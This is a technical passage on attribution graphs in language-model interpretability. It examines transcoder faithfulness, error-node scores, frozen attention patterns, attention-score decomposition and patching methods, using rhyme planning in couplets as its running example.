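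To test mechanistic faithfulness, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the local replacement model and the original, for example by altering one feature's activity at one position. They held the attention patterns fixed in both. At every later layer, they subtracted the activity of an unchanged run to isolate the effect of the change, then compared the effects in the two models. Cosine similarity is 1 when the effects have the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was 0.8 and the normalised squared error was 0.4. Two effects of equal size with that cosine similarity would have an error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so the local replacement model gets the size of the effect about right but its direction wrong by about 37 degrees.

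Over further layers, the direction becomes gradually less accurate, and the size can be far off, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators cause the size error, because the original model rescales its residual stream after a change and the local replacement model does not. Per-layer transcoders did about equally well on direction. Their error was smaller after one layer, but in the largest ones it then grew somewhat faster.

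Another test gave a better result. On 20 prompts, the researchers switched off every feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. The two results are compatible because a graph can show fairly well which features matter most to which others while still predicting the size of an effect poorly, particularly many layers later. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate only "at a very coarse level".

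### Why an exact match proves nothing about mechanism

The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model matches the original exactly, so the match doesn't show that the transcoder is accurate. If a transcoder always output zero, the error terms would equal the whole MLP outputs, and the graph would still match the original model perfectly without containing a single feature.

The local replacement model differs from the original model only when something changes, because its error terms are constants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an MLP outputs 10, the transcoder predicts 7, and the error term supplies the missing 3. If a change earlier in the network raises the MLP's output to 15 but the transcoder's prediction only to 9, the local replacement model gives 9 + 3 = 12. The exact match before the change depended on the error term, so it didn't show how the transcoder would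 respond.

Even a transcoder with no error on its training data can work differently from the MLP it imitates. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting: many algorithms put a list in the same order, and the sorted list does not reveal which of them ran. Olah's note is informal and asks for low confidence throughout, but its example is easy to check. The network to imitate computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons per input:

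$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Trained on random inputs, a transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one particular input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, recur in 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder now learned a feature that responds to this input as a whole and writes out the whole answer. The original network treats this input like any other. The transcoder memorised it because the sparsity penalty makes one active feature cheaper than three.

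Text that recurs in training data is an obvious place for this to happen in a language model. If a transcoder had learned a single feature for a stock phrase, a graph could show the model reciting a line that it actually composed. The graph could also show the model composing towards an ending that was already part of the feature.

Olah distinguishes unfaithfulness from a lack of simplicity, where the features capture the right mechanism but split it into too many pieces. The two can be hard to tell apart. In a review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues mention evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show a lookup table, with separate features for particular combinations of numbers. Those features might accurately describe the helix piece by piece, or they might represent the wrong mechanism.

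### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip steps

Cross-layer transcoders are attractive because they merge repeated features, but this merging may leave out interactions between features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a per-layer graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph shows none of this back-and-forth. Ameisen and colleagues call this a case of unfaithfulness to the extent that the original model really works this way. The per-layer graph doesn't establish that it does, because that graph also comes from a trained imitation of the model.

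Settling such a case requires a model whose workings are known in advance. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a toy model that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers set the weights by hand so that the first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this model reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table, mapping the inputs directly to the final answer. A per-layer transcoder kept the two steps separate.

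The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoder vectors end to end. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joint length of $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, while four separate features that each write one such vector to one layer have a total length of 4. The penalty also levels off as a feature's contribution grows. Once an early feature is active, having it also do the work of later layers therefore adds little to the penalty, and nothing in the training objective rewards keeping the intermediate step.

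The evidence from real language models is suggestive at best, because nobody knows their true circuits. The same study compared the two kinds of transcoder on Gemma-2 2B's continuation of the MIT software licence, which the model has memorised. In the per-layer graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs contribute alongside the memorised wording. In the cross-layer graph, the output depends almost directly on the words of the licence, as in pure recall. The two graphs can't both be complete, but either transcoder could be at fault. A toy model with only 16 possible inputs also makes a lookup table unusually easy to learn.

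In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that in two open cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature used its connections to later layers, the less it tended to resemble any single neuron of the original model (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). They regard this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections do not reflect the model's own computation.

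Anthropic built the graphs for the rabbit couplet with a cross-layer transcoder, whose shortcuts between layers can merge steps that the model takes one after another at the line break. A shortcut cannot by itself move a step from the line break to a different word, because a feature writes only at the position where it is active and the transcoder has to reproduce the MLP outputs at every position. Shortcuts therefore cast less doubt on the claim that candidate rhymes are active at the line break than on any claim about the sequence of steps that produced them there.

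### Error nodes and the two scores

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. If a model formed a plan that the transcoder had no feature for, the plan could appear as an influential error node at the line break, and the graph would not show what that node represented or where it came from.

In one of the worst cases for error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software with scrambled letters and mixed-up capitals. The model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see refusal features at the start of the reply but could not trace what had activated them. A transcoder is likely to do badly on text this unusual, but the problem extends to other prompts. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that error nodes block the tracing of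 important circuits "in many cases".

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence error nodes account for. Both start from the table of rescaled edge weights used for pruning, in which the weights of the edges into each node sum to one. These weights can be pictured as probabilities in a random walk backwards through the graph, starting at the output. Each step moves to one of the nodes that feed the current node, with a probability equal to that node's share. The walk ends at a node that nothing feeds, which is either a token of the text or an error node.

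- The **replacement score** is the probability that the walk ends at a token and not at an error node.
- The **completeness score** is the expected number of steps that avoid error nodes, divided by the expected number of steps overall.

If $I_t$ is the influence of node $t$ on the output (with $I = 1$ for the output itself) and $e_t$ is the share of its input that comes from error nodes, then

$$\text{replacement} = \frac{\sum_{\text{tokens}} I}{\sum_{\text{tokens}} I + \sum_{\text{errors}} I}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t I_t},$$

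where the sums for completeness run over the output and all the features.

A toy graph shows how far apart the scores can be. Suppose the output takes 0.8 of its input from a feature and 0.2 from an error node. The feature takes 0.6 of its input from a token and 0.4 from another error node. Then

$$\text{replacement} = 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.8} \approx 0.71.$$

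Although the completeness score is fairly high at 0.71, more than half of the influence on this output has not been traced to its origin. The completeness score gives partial credit for each well-explained step, while the replacement score counts only unbroken paths from the text to the output.

The best-known published scores, a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, come from one example graph, for a prompt about patent examiners that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". They are not averages over the 260 prompts on which Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs. With per-layer transcoders, completeness for the same prompt was 0.78 and the replacement score was 0.37.

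Path length probably explains most of that gap in replacement. If every step loses the same share to error nodes, completeness equals the share that survives one step, and replacement equals that share raised to the power of the number of steps. On the Copenhagen prompt, paths from the text to the output averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Raising the completeness scores to these powers gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the published replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. This is only a rough check because the lengths come from a different prompt. But it suggests that the cross-layer graph scored better mainly because it had fewer steps, and a transcoder that skips real steps would score better for the same reason.

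Neither score measures mechanistic faithfulness. The cross-layer transcoder for the logical formula made no errors, so a graph built from it would score 1 on both while showing the wrong steps. The scores also use absolute values, so a feature that suppresses the output counts as much as one that supports it.

The scores also don't track how closely the replacement model's output matches the original's. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues gave transcoders for the small model GPT-2 extra training to improve this match. KL divergence, which measures the gap between the two models' predictions and is 0 if they are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, while reconstruction error barely changed. The replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

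### What the scores leave out after pruning and editing

Researchers often publish scores calculated on a fuller graph than the one they show. To score a pruned graph, they can add each removed feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position, then recalculate the scores. In one of the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues built for an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept by the default setting, and 0.58 with the 27 kept by a stricter setting.

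The simplified diagrams researchers use to present their findings leave out still more. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score them, because the diagrams omit necessary but dull parts such as features for "this is a maths problem". Neuronpedia does calculate scores for a user's hand-made selection. According to the definitions in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), these scores count only the influence that passes through features the user has grouped. A Neuronpedia score may therefore differ widely from the score for an unpruned graph, even with the same transcoder and prompt.

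A transcoder can also become less accurate when the model it was trained on changes. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited single facts in the weights of Gemma-2 2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and kept using a cross-layer transcoder trained on the unedited model. Over 20 trials, the replacement score on prompts about the edited fact fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related, unedited facts. Friedman and Song conclude that error nodes had absorbed what the transcoder could no longer model. Training the transcoder further on general text from the edited model did not restore the replacement score.

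An error at a single step can produce a difference this large. In an invented chain of five steps with no error anywhere, both scores are 1. If the step nearest the text instead takes 30 percent of its input from an error node, replacement falls to 0.7, but completeness falls only to $(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.7)/5 = 0.94$. Anyone who checked only completeness would hardly notice that nearly a third of the influence could not be traced to its source.

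A transcoder's average score is of little use for studying planning. The transcoder is most likely to miss what the model learned after the transcoder was trained, including any new tendency to look ahead, and the resulting errors can be confined to prompts where that tendency matters.

### Graphs built from neurons

Some researchers have responded to these problems by going back to neurons. The contributions of an MLP layer's neurons add up exactly to its output, so a graph that includes all of them needs no error nodes. The traditional objection is that neurons are hard to interpret and that too many take part in any one computation. In the comparisons by Ameisen and colleagues, neurons did clearly worse than transcoders.

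*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the second half of the objection. The researchers looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are", and found that about 200 were enough. When they set all the others to their average activity, the model's preference for the correct verb form stayed almost as strong. Part of the improvement over earlier attempts came from measuring the neurons themselves instead of the layer's combined output, which made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and the rest came from a better attribution method. The researchers also traced the step from city to state to capital in an instruction-tuned version of the model, and steered it by changing small sets of neurons.

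Arora and colleagues use terms in ways that can mislead anyone comparing papers. Their "faithfulness" measures output, specifically whether the chosen neurons alone preserve the model's preference. Their "completeness" measures how much of the preference survives when they disable the chosen neurons, so the ideal value is 0. A completeness of 0.1 is therefore an excellent result by their definition, though it would be a very poor one for an attribution graph.

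Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders add less to neurons than most people had assumed. In 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many features closely copy a single neuron, in both what they respond to and what they write. These "neuron features" are a minority of all features but much more active than the rest. In late layers, they often account for half or more of all feature activity.

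They also built a replacement model that kept only the most active neurons at each token, about 50, and trained a small linear correction for those neurons' output. It matched the original model's predictions better than a replacement model made with transcoders did, but it reconstructed the MLP outputs considerably worse. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore improves its reconstruction without changing what the model predicts. Neurons had no general advantage on the replacement score, however. At the usual numbers of active units, one family of transcoders scored higher than neurons and another did not.

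They measured mechanistic faithfulness with the Jacobian, the table of how much each output of a layer changes when each input changes slightly. Olah had proposed the Jacobian as a training target. Matching it removed the memorised feature from the absolute-value model, though Olah would not expect a perfect match in a real model. On a layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the MLP's, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, and all the other features together scored about 0.05.

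Which features a transcoder learns also depends heavily on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values and counted the features that appeared in both. With a million features in each transcoder, only about 22,000 appeared in both, roughly the number of neurons in the layer if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. If a feature disappears when the transcoder is retrained, it is weak evidence about what the model contains.

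Transcoders can still be useful for studying plans despite these results, because neurons did poorly on very specific concepts. For common two-word phrases, the transcoder's best feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. A planned rhyme word is also a specific concept, and a graph made of neurons may contain no unit that anyone could label "rabbit". The Jacobian also covers only very small changes, whereas tests of planning usually involve large ones. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model really represents the specific concepts that transcoders find. If a planning claim depends on one such feature, it would help to know whether the feature reappears in a second transcoder.

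### Features that are missing because they are inactive

An attribution graph has nodes only for active features. This keeps graphs small, but the explanation for a model's behavior is sometimes that a feature was inactive, and the graph doesn't show this.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example from their work on made-up answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote the reply that it can't answer, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. When the model invents an answer, the key fact may be that the "can't answer" features were off. The graph for the invented answer leaves those features out, and the omission lowers neither score, because both scores cover only the nodes in the graph.

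Planning involves suppression whenever a model settles on one option and drops another. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break of the couplet, so the graph could show both. If other features had completely suppressed a third rhyme, the graph would look the same as if the model had never represented that word. Researchers who suspect that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph by hand. To find candidates, Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of similar prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looked at the features that were active in at least one of the two. This works when a researcher can think of the right contrast, which for a rhyme the model never wrote means guessing the word.

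### Why scores for separate graphs do not multiply

A claim about a whole line of verse needs several graphs, one for each word to explain. Each graph's replacement score is a share of the influence on one output within that graph, so multiplying the scores does not give the share explained for the whole line. For seven graphs with a score of 0.61 each, the product is $0.61^7 \approx 0.03$, but this does not mean that the graphs together explain 3 percent of the line. Multiplication is valid for next-token probabilities because their product is the probability of the passage.

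The replacement score counts influence from any token in the text as fully explained, even if the model wrote that token. Suppose that in a graph for "rabbit", 40 percent of the influence starts at the user's first line, 50 percent at the model's own word "like", and 10 percent at error nodes, for a replacement score of 0.9. If the graph for "like" scores only 0.5, multiplying the two scores gives 0.45, while tracing the influence of "like" back through its own graph gives $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.65$.

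Even 0.65 would be hard to defend, because calculating it assumes that influence passes smoothly through the choice of a word. A small rise in the logit of "like" has no effect on "rabbit" if the model writes "like" anyway. If a change makes the model write another word, the old graph for "rabbit" no longer applies because the text is different.

The graphs also share errors. The model's state at the line break is the same in the pass that produces "like" and the pass that produces "rabbit", so an error node there represents the same transcoder error in both graphs. Multiplying the scores would penalise that error twice, as if it were two independent errors.

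Scores for short and long texts are not directly comparable. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) built graphs of whole conversations with Qwen-2.5 7B, using features that describe a complete turn instead of a single token. As the conversations grew from two turns to six, completeness and replacement scores rose, but the edge weights predicted the effects of changing a feature less accurately.

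## Accounting for the attention patterns that the graph holds fixed

Even with perfect transcoders, an attribution graph would be incomplete, because transcoders replace only the MLP layers. An attention head's query-key (QK) circuit determines where the head reads from, and its output-value (OV) circuit determines what it moves. An attribution graph traces the OV circuit but treats the attention pattern produced by the QK circuit as fixed.

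The OV circuit is the matrix product $W_O W_V$. The QK circuit computes a query from the residual stream at the reading position $i$ and a key from the stream at each position $j$ that the head could read from. The match between query and key is the attention score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into the attention weights. Apart from a constant scaling factor,

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}},$$

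where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's learned query and key matrices.

This gap matters most for claims that span several tokens, because inside the network, a state at one position can affect a later position only through attention. In the couplet, the edge from the "rabbit" features on the newline to the "say rabbit" features at "starving" therefore runs through attention heads. The edge is evidence that the later position used information from the newline, but the graph doesn't explain why those heads attended to the newline rather than to "carrot".

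A review from November, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes freezing the attention patterns as part of the method.

### A change that a frozen graph cannot predict

Suppose a head near the end of a line can read from two positions, the newline with a score of 2 and another word with a score of 0 (these numbers are invented). The weights are then $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$ for the newline and 0.12 for the other word. If a "rabbit" feature on the newline would add 10 units to "say rabbit" at a weight of 1, it adds 8.8 at a weight of 0.88.

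Now suppose that the score of 2 depends on a feature at the reading position that is active when a line is about to end. Suppressing this feature makes both scores 0, so the weights become 0.5 and 0.5, and the contribution from the newline falls from 8.8 to 5. The frozen graph keeps the weight at 0.88 and still predicts 8.8. The end-of-line feature might have no edge to "say rabbit", and pruning could then remove it from the graph even though more than two-fifths of the signal depends on it.

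Competition between positions can cause a similar error. If a third word also had a score of 2, the newline's weight would drop to $e^2/(2e^2+1) \approx 0.47$, even if that word contributed nothing to "say rabbit". A frozen graph would make such a word look irrelevant, because its only effect is to divert attention.

### Three prompts where attention did the important work

Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention patterns were not central to the computation. They reported that, on many other prompts, holding these patterns fixed made their graphs "essentially useless".

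The simplest example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". This is induction, in which a model continues a pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what came next. The graph has strong direct edges from "Sally" features on the first "Sally" to the output "Sally", so it shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text. It leaves out the interesting step, which is that an attention head read from "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Earlier methods could find that step even in tiny two-layer models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that the new graphs might count as a regression here.

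The second prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to features on the tokens that follow "(B)" and to the letter itself, but it omits the step in which the model picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on correct answers to such questions. Their interventions showed that these features were crucial, but they could only guess at how the features directed attention.

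The third is a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), which the model completes with "grand" (large). Its graph has edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, so something between the two positions must have inverted the meaning. The researchers suspected "opposite heads", attention heads that turn a concept into its opposite, but each edge is a sum over all heads and does not identify them. The graph also does not show why such heads would be active on this prompt and not on every other mention of a small thing.

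An attribution graph can also make an important word seem unimportant. In the graph for the acronym of the fictional National Digital Analytics Group, "National" has very little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing attention patterns, an effect the method cannot detect.

The faithfulness tests of March 2025 could not have revealed this, because the researchers froze attention in both models. In the toy case above, both models would have kept the weight at 0.88 and agreed perfectly, but the weight in the original model would have moved to 0.5 if its attention had run normally. The published similarity figures therefore measure how well the transcoder imitates the MLP layers under fixed attention. The mismatch may well be larger when attention can change.

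Freezing attention during an intervention also nearly guarantees that some experiments will confirm the graph. If a graph has a direct edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A must reduce the input to B by roughly the predicted amount, because the same fixed weights connect them in both models. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this. Such an experiment is informative only about whether the effect continues from B to later features and to the output.

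### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

In July 2025 Anthropic published a partial repair. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that an attention score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the query side and in the key side separately. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

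$$s_{ij} = \sum_{f}\sum_{g} a_f\, a_g\; v_f^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_g \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error}.$$

Here $f$ runs over the features active at the reading position and $g$ over those active at the position it reads from. Each feature has an activation $a$ and a vector $v$. In the toy case, the score of 2 could come from a "line about to end" feature with activation 4 and an "end of line" feature on the newline with activation 1, with a weight of 0.5 between them, since $4 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 2$. Suppressing either feature would remove the whole score. The researcher sorts the terms by size and reads the labels on the largest pairs.

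This decomposition is useful only for heads that matter to the graph, so the method also calculates a head loading, the share of an edge that each head carries. For an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$, the loading of head $h$ is

$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, v_s\right) \alpha^{h}_{ts}.$$

These loadings are very hard to compute in transcoder graphs because an edge can span many layers and pass through a chain of heads. With 10 heads per layer, an edge across three layers has 11 options at each layer (one of the heads or none), which gives $11^3 = 1{,}331$ routes before counting the positions in between. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge can then pass through several heads in parallel, but not through a chain of them.

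The new graphs supplied much of what was missing from the explanation of "Aunt Sally". The heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the prompt respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads mark "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching "first name" features at "Sally" with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the word before. When the researchers removed only the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the important heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt.

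That experiment required changing roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. The researchers suspect that when one head stops reading from a position, a later head compensates. When the other heads were frozen, fewer than half as many changes were enough to produce the same effect. A frozen graph also omits this kind of backup, because it contains only the routes the model used on the original run.

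On the French prompt, a small group of heads carried the edges from "small" to "large". Suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made the model much less likely to write "grand", and it began to predict words close to "petit", such as "faible" (weak). Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. On the multiple-choice question, the important heads generally tended to attend to correct answers, and did so more strongly when the context called for a choice between options. The researchers tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features on 1945 and adding them to a wrong option. They could not determine how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other words.

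The clearest reason for tracing attention comes from a question about bananas. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the decisive features receive their input from rather generic noun and banana features on the word "banana", and differences between those inputs do not explain the different answers. The main difference is which heads carry the signal, with one set reading from "banana" when the colour fits and another when it does not. When Kamath and colleagues changed only the queries of these heads, replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one, the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No".

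The heads tested directly whether the colour in the question matched the banana. The researchers had expected the model first to work out that bananas are yellow and then to compare this with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that first step. The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear signs that the model had computed the answer first. A researcher who filled the gap in a frozen graph with the most natural explanation would have got this wrong, and could make the same mistake about planning.

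### What the method costs and still leaves out

Kamath and colleagues call their method "somewhat brute force" because it has to consider so many terms. If 200 features are active at each of two positions, the method must consider 40,000 feature pairs for a single head. Several unrelated pairs can also contribute to one score. On a version of the prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", the word "Mary" matched features for the token after "Mary", while features for aunts' names matched each other. The researchers describe even this account as a dramatic oversimplification.

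A single score also doesn't determine an attention weight, because each weight depends on all the scores together. A head may therefore read from the newline mainly because other positions have low scores. The method does produce the negative terms that lower those scores, but a researcher has to look for them by hand. Many models also encode position by rotating queries and keys, which affects the scores in a way that features of the residual stream do not capture. The researchers left the role of position in the "Aunt Sally" case for later work. Position could matter for verse, where line breaks recur at fairly regular distances.

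Replacing transcoders with autoencoders on the residual stream gives an account of attention, but it also makes the account of the MLP layers less reliable. Unlike transcoders, these autoencoders do not make the effect of one feature on another linear for a given prompt. Attributions through MLP layers may therefore hold only for very small changes around that prompt, or be hard to interpret.

The labels on heads are local too, because Kamath and colleagues name a head after what it does on the prompt they are studying and do not expect it to do only that elsewhere. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for examining what a head does across a wide range of text. Other groups study the query-key circuit without attribution graphs, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reviews several of their techniques.

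### Replacing the attention layers

A more ambitious fix is to train an interpretable substitute for attention, as transcoders are for MLPs. Anthropic described one attempt, the multitoken transcoder, in an April 2025 update on its Transformer Circuits Thread site. It takes in the residual stream over the whole text and predicts how an attention layer, or an entire layer of the model, changes it. Kamath and colleagues tried this approach before settling on autoencoders, and found that its errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

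*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which replaces a layer's attention heads with a much larger set of simple heads. Each simple head writes in a single direction, and few are active at a time. The aim is to separate behaviours that the original model spreads over several heads or mixes in one. In the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers combined Lorsa with transcoders to replace both layers of a two-layer model. The resulting graph for induction showed both what the heads moved and why they read from the right word, but the model was too small to show anything more interesting.

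The attention nodes in the OpenMOSS project's graphs of Qwen3-1.7B are Lorsa heads of this kind. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a user who selects an attention node sees which query features and key features contributed most to its attention score, individually and in pairs. In an ordinary graph, getting the same information would require analyzing each head separately. But Lorsa heads, like transcoders, are trained to imitate parts of the model, so the same questions about mechanistic faithfulness apply to them.

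*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that each position attends to far fewer others, then uses cross-layer transcoders to build attribution graphs for the original and sparse models. To account for 90 percent of an edge, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. In one example, five heads did what took more than forty in the original. This makes the attention much easier to examine, but the explanation applies to the retrained model, which might not preserve any planning mechanism the original had.

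### Attention in the planning experiments

Nobody appears to have applied either repair to a planning case. Kamath and colleagues did not return to the rabbit couplet, and Lin and colleagues used the capital of Texas as their example for the new attention graphs. Qwen3-1.7B is also a poor model for studying planning. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, it always wrote "a", even when the upcoming noun required "an", and steering it towards a new rhyme changed the words of the line no more than random sampling did.

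Hanna and Ameisen's work on couplets in the larger Qwen-3 models comes closest to a planning study that examines attention. They propose that features active near the end of the second line shape the queries of certain heads, while "end of line" features at the end of the first line shape the keys, so that the heads retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. Their graphs contain both groups of features, but the edges don't include effects on attention patterns, so they had to test the idea by other means.

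The researchers first strongly suppressed the "near end of line" features throughout the second line, on couplets that the models had originally rhymed correctly. Rhyming accuracy fell below 20 percent in every model but the smallest. Suppressing the "end of line" features on the first line reduced accuracy by a similar amount. Boosting the "near end of line" features early in the second line made the models rhyme more than two tokens sooner.

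They then found the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line dropped most when they suppressed the "near end of line" features. In a separate run, they left the features alone and redirected only those heads' attention to the start of the text, where it had gone under suppression. The models again rhymed far less often, though accuracy was 20 to 30 percent higher than when the features themselves were suppressed. Attention in these five heads therefore accounts for part of the features' effect. The rest may run through other heads or routes that do not involve attention.

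This matters for judging whether the models planned. According to Hanna and Ameisen, the models begin the second line with little planning and retrieve the rhyme when the line is nearly over. An edge from the first line to the rhyme word is equally consistent with this late lookup and with an early plan. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know when the model reads the rhyme and what causes it to do so. The cause depends on the QK circuit.

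Gemma2 9B seems to work differently. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found two heads, in layers 30 and 31, that attend only to the last word of the first line and the newline after it. They attend there from every token of the second line, but the information they retrieve makes a significant difference only at some tokens, usually late in the line. The timing of this effect therefore cannot come from a change in where the heads attend. Maar and colleagues found that later MLP layers turn the retrieved information into specific predictions.

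To measure the importance of these two heads, they changed the state at the newline so that the model favoured a different rhyme. After a first line ending in "brick", for example, the change shifted the model's preference from "every trick" to "sun and rain". They then restored the original newline state but set the two heads' outputs to those produced under the change. In this example, the heads alone reproduced 89 percent of the shift in preference, and the range over four couplets was 59 to 93 percent.

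These figures show that the two heads carry much of the rhyme information, at least in those four couplets. A head's output depends on both its attention weights and the content it retrieves, and the change at the newline could have altered the keys as well as that content. The experiment therefore does not separate the two effects or explain why the heads attend where they do.

A test on the larger Gemma3 27B shows that information about a planned rhyme may also reach later tokens from more than one position. When Maar and colleagues blocked all attention to both the last word of the first line and the newline, the model could no longer rhyme well. It could still rhyme when they blocked only one of the two, although its lines led up to the rhyme best when neither was blocked. A large edge from the newline in a frozen graph would therefore not mean that the model needed the newline to rhyme.

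For the rabbit couplet, the July 2025 method could show whether the "rabbit" features help draw attention to the newline, which the published graphs leave open. A researcher would find the heads that carry the edge from the newline to "say rabbit" and break down their attention scores. If the main key feature is a general "end of line" feature, the heads would attend to the newline whatever word it held, and the frozen graph would fairly represent how much the "rabbit" features contribute. If the "rabbit" features themselves attract the attention, suppressing them would remove the content and also reduce attention to the newline, so the edge in the frozen graph would understate their effect.

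## Testing a suspected plan by changing the model's internal state

The edge from the "rabbit" features on the newline to the "say rabbit" features at "starving" is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test it, a researcher suppresses or boosts features at the newline in the original model, or injects features that were inactive there, and sees what line the model then writes.

A confirmed prediction is not always evidence, however, because the design of the experiment guarantees some of the results.

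### Constrained patching

A cross-layer feature writes to the MLP outputs of many layers. Adding or subtracting its decoder vector at each of those layers during a normal run can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3, and that in the original model the activity in layer 2 helps to cause the activity in layer 3. Changing layer 2 then already changes layer 3, and the change made directly at layer 3 is added to that. Over many layers, the excess can become large.

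Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by working out all the changes in advance, a method they call constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose the features to change, a multiplier $M$ for their activations, and a last layer $L$ for the patch. An $M$ of 0 switches a feature off, −1 reverses it and 5 boosts it fivefold.
3. At each layer up to $L$, add the change in the feature's contribution to the recorded MLP output.
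4. Run the model again with the MLP outputs up to layer $L$ held at these new values. Beyond layer $L$, the model's own MLPs respond as usual. The attention patterns keep their recorded values throughout.
5. Compare the later features and the output probabilities with those of the unchanged run.

For a feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$, step 3 amounts to

$$\tilde{y}^{\,\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a_s\,d_s^{\,\ell}, \qquad \ell_s \le \ell \le L,$$

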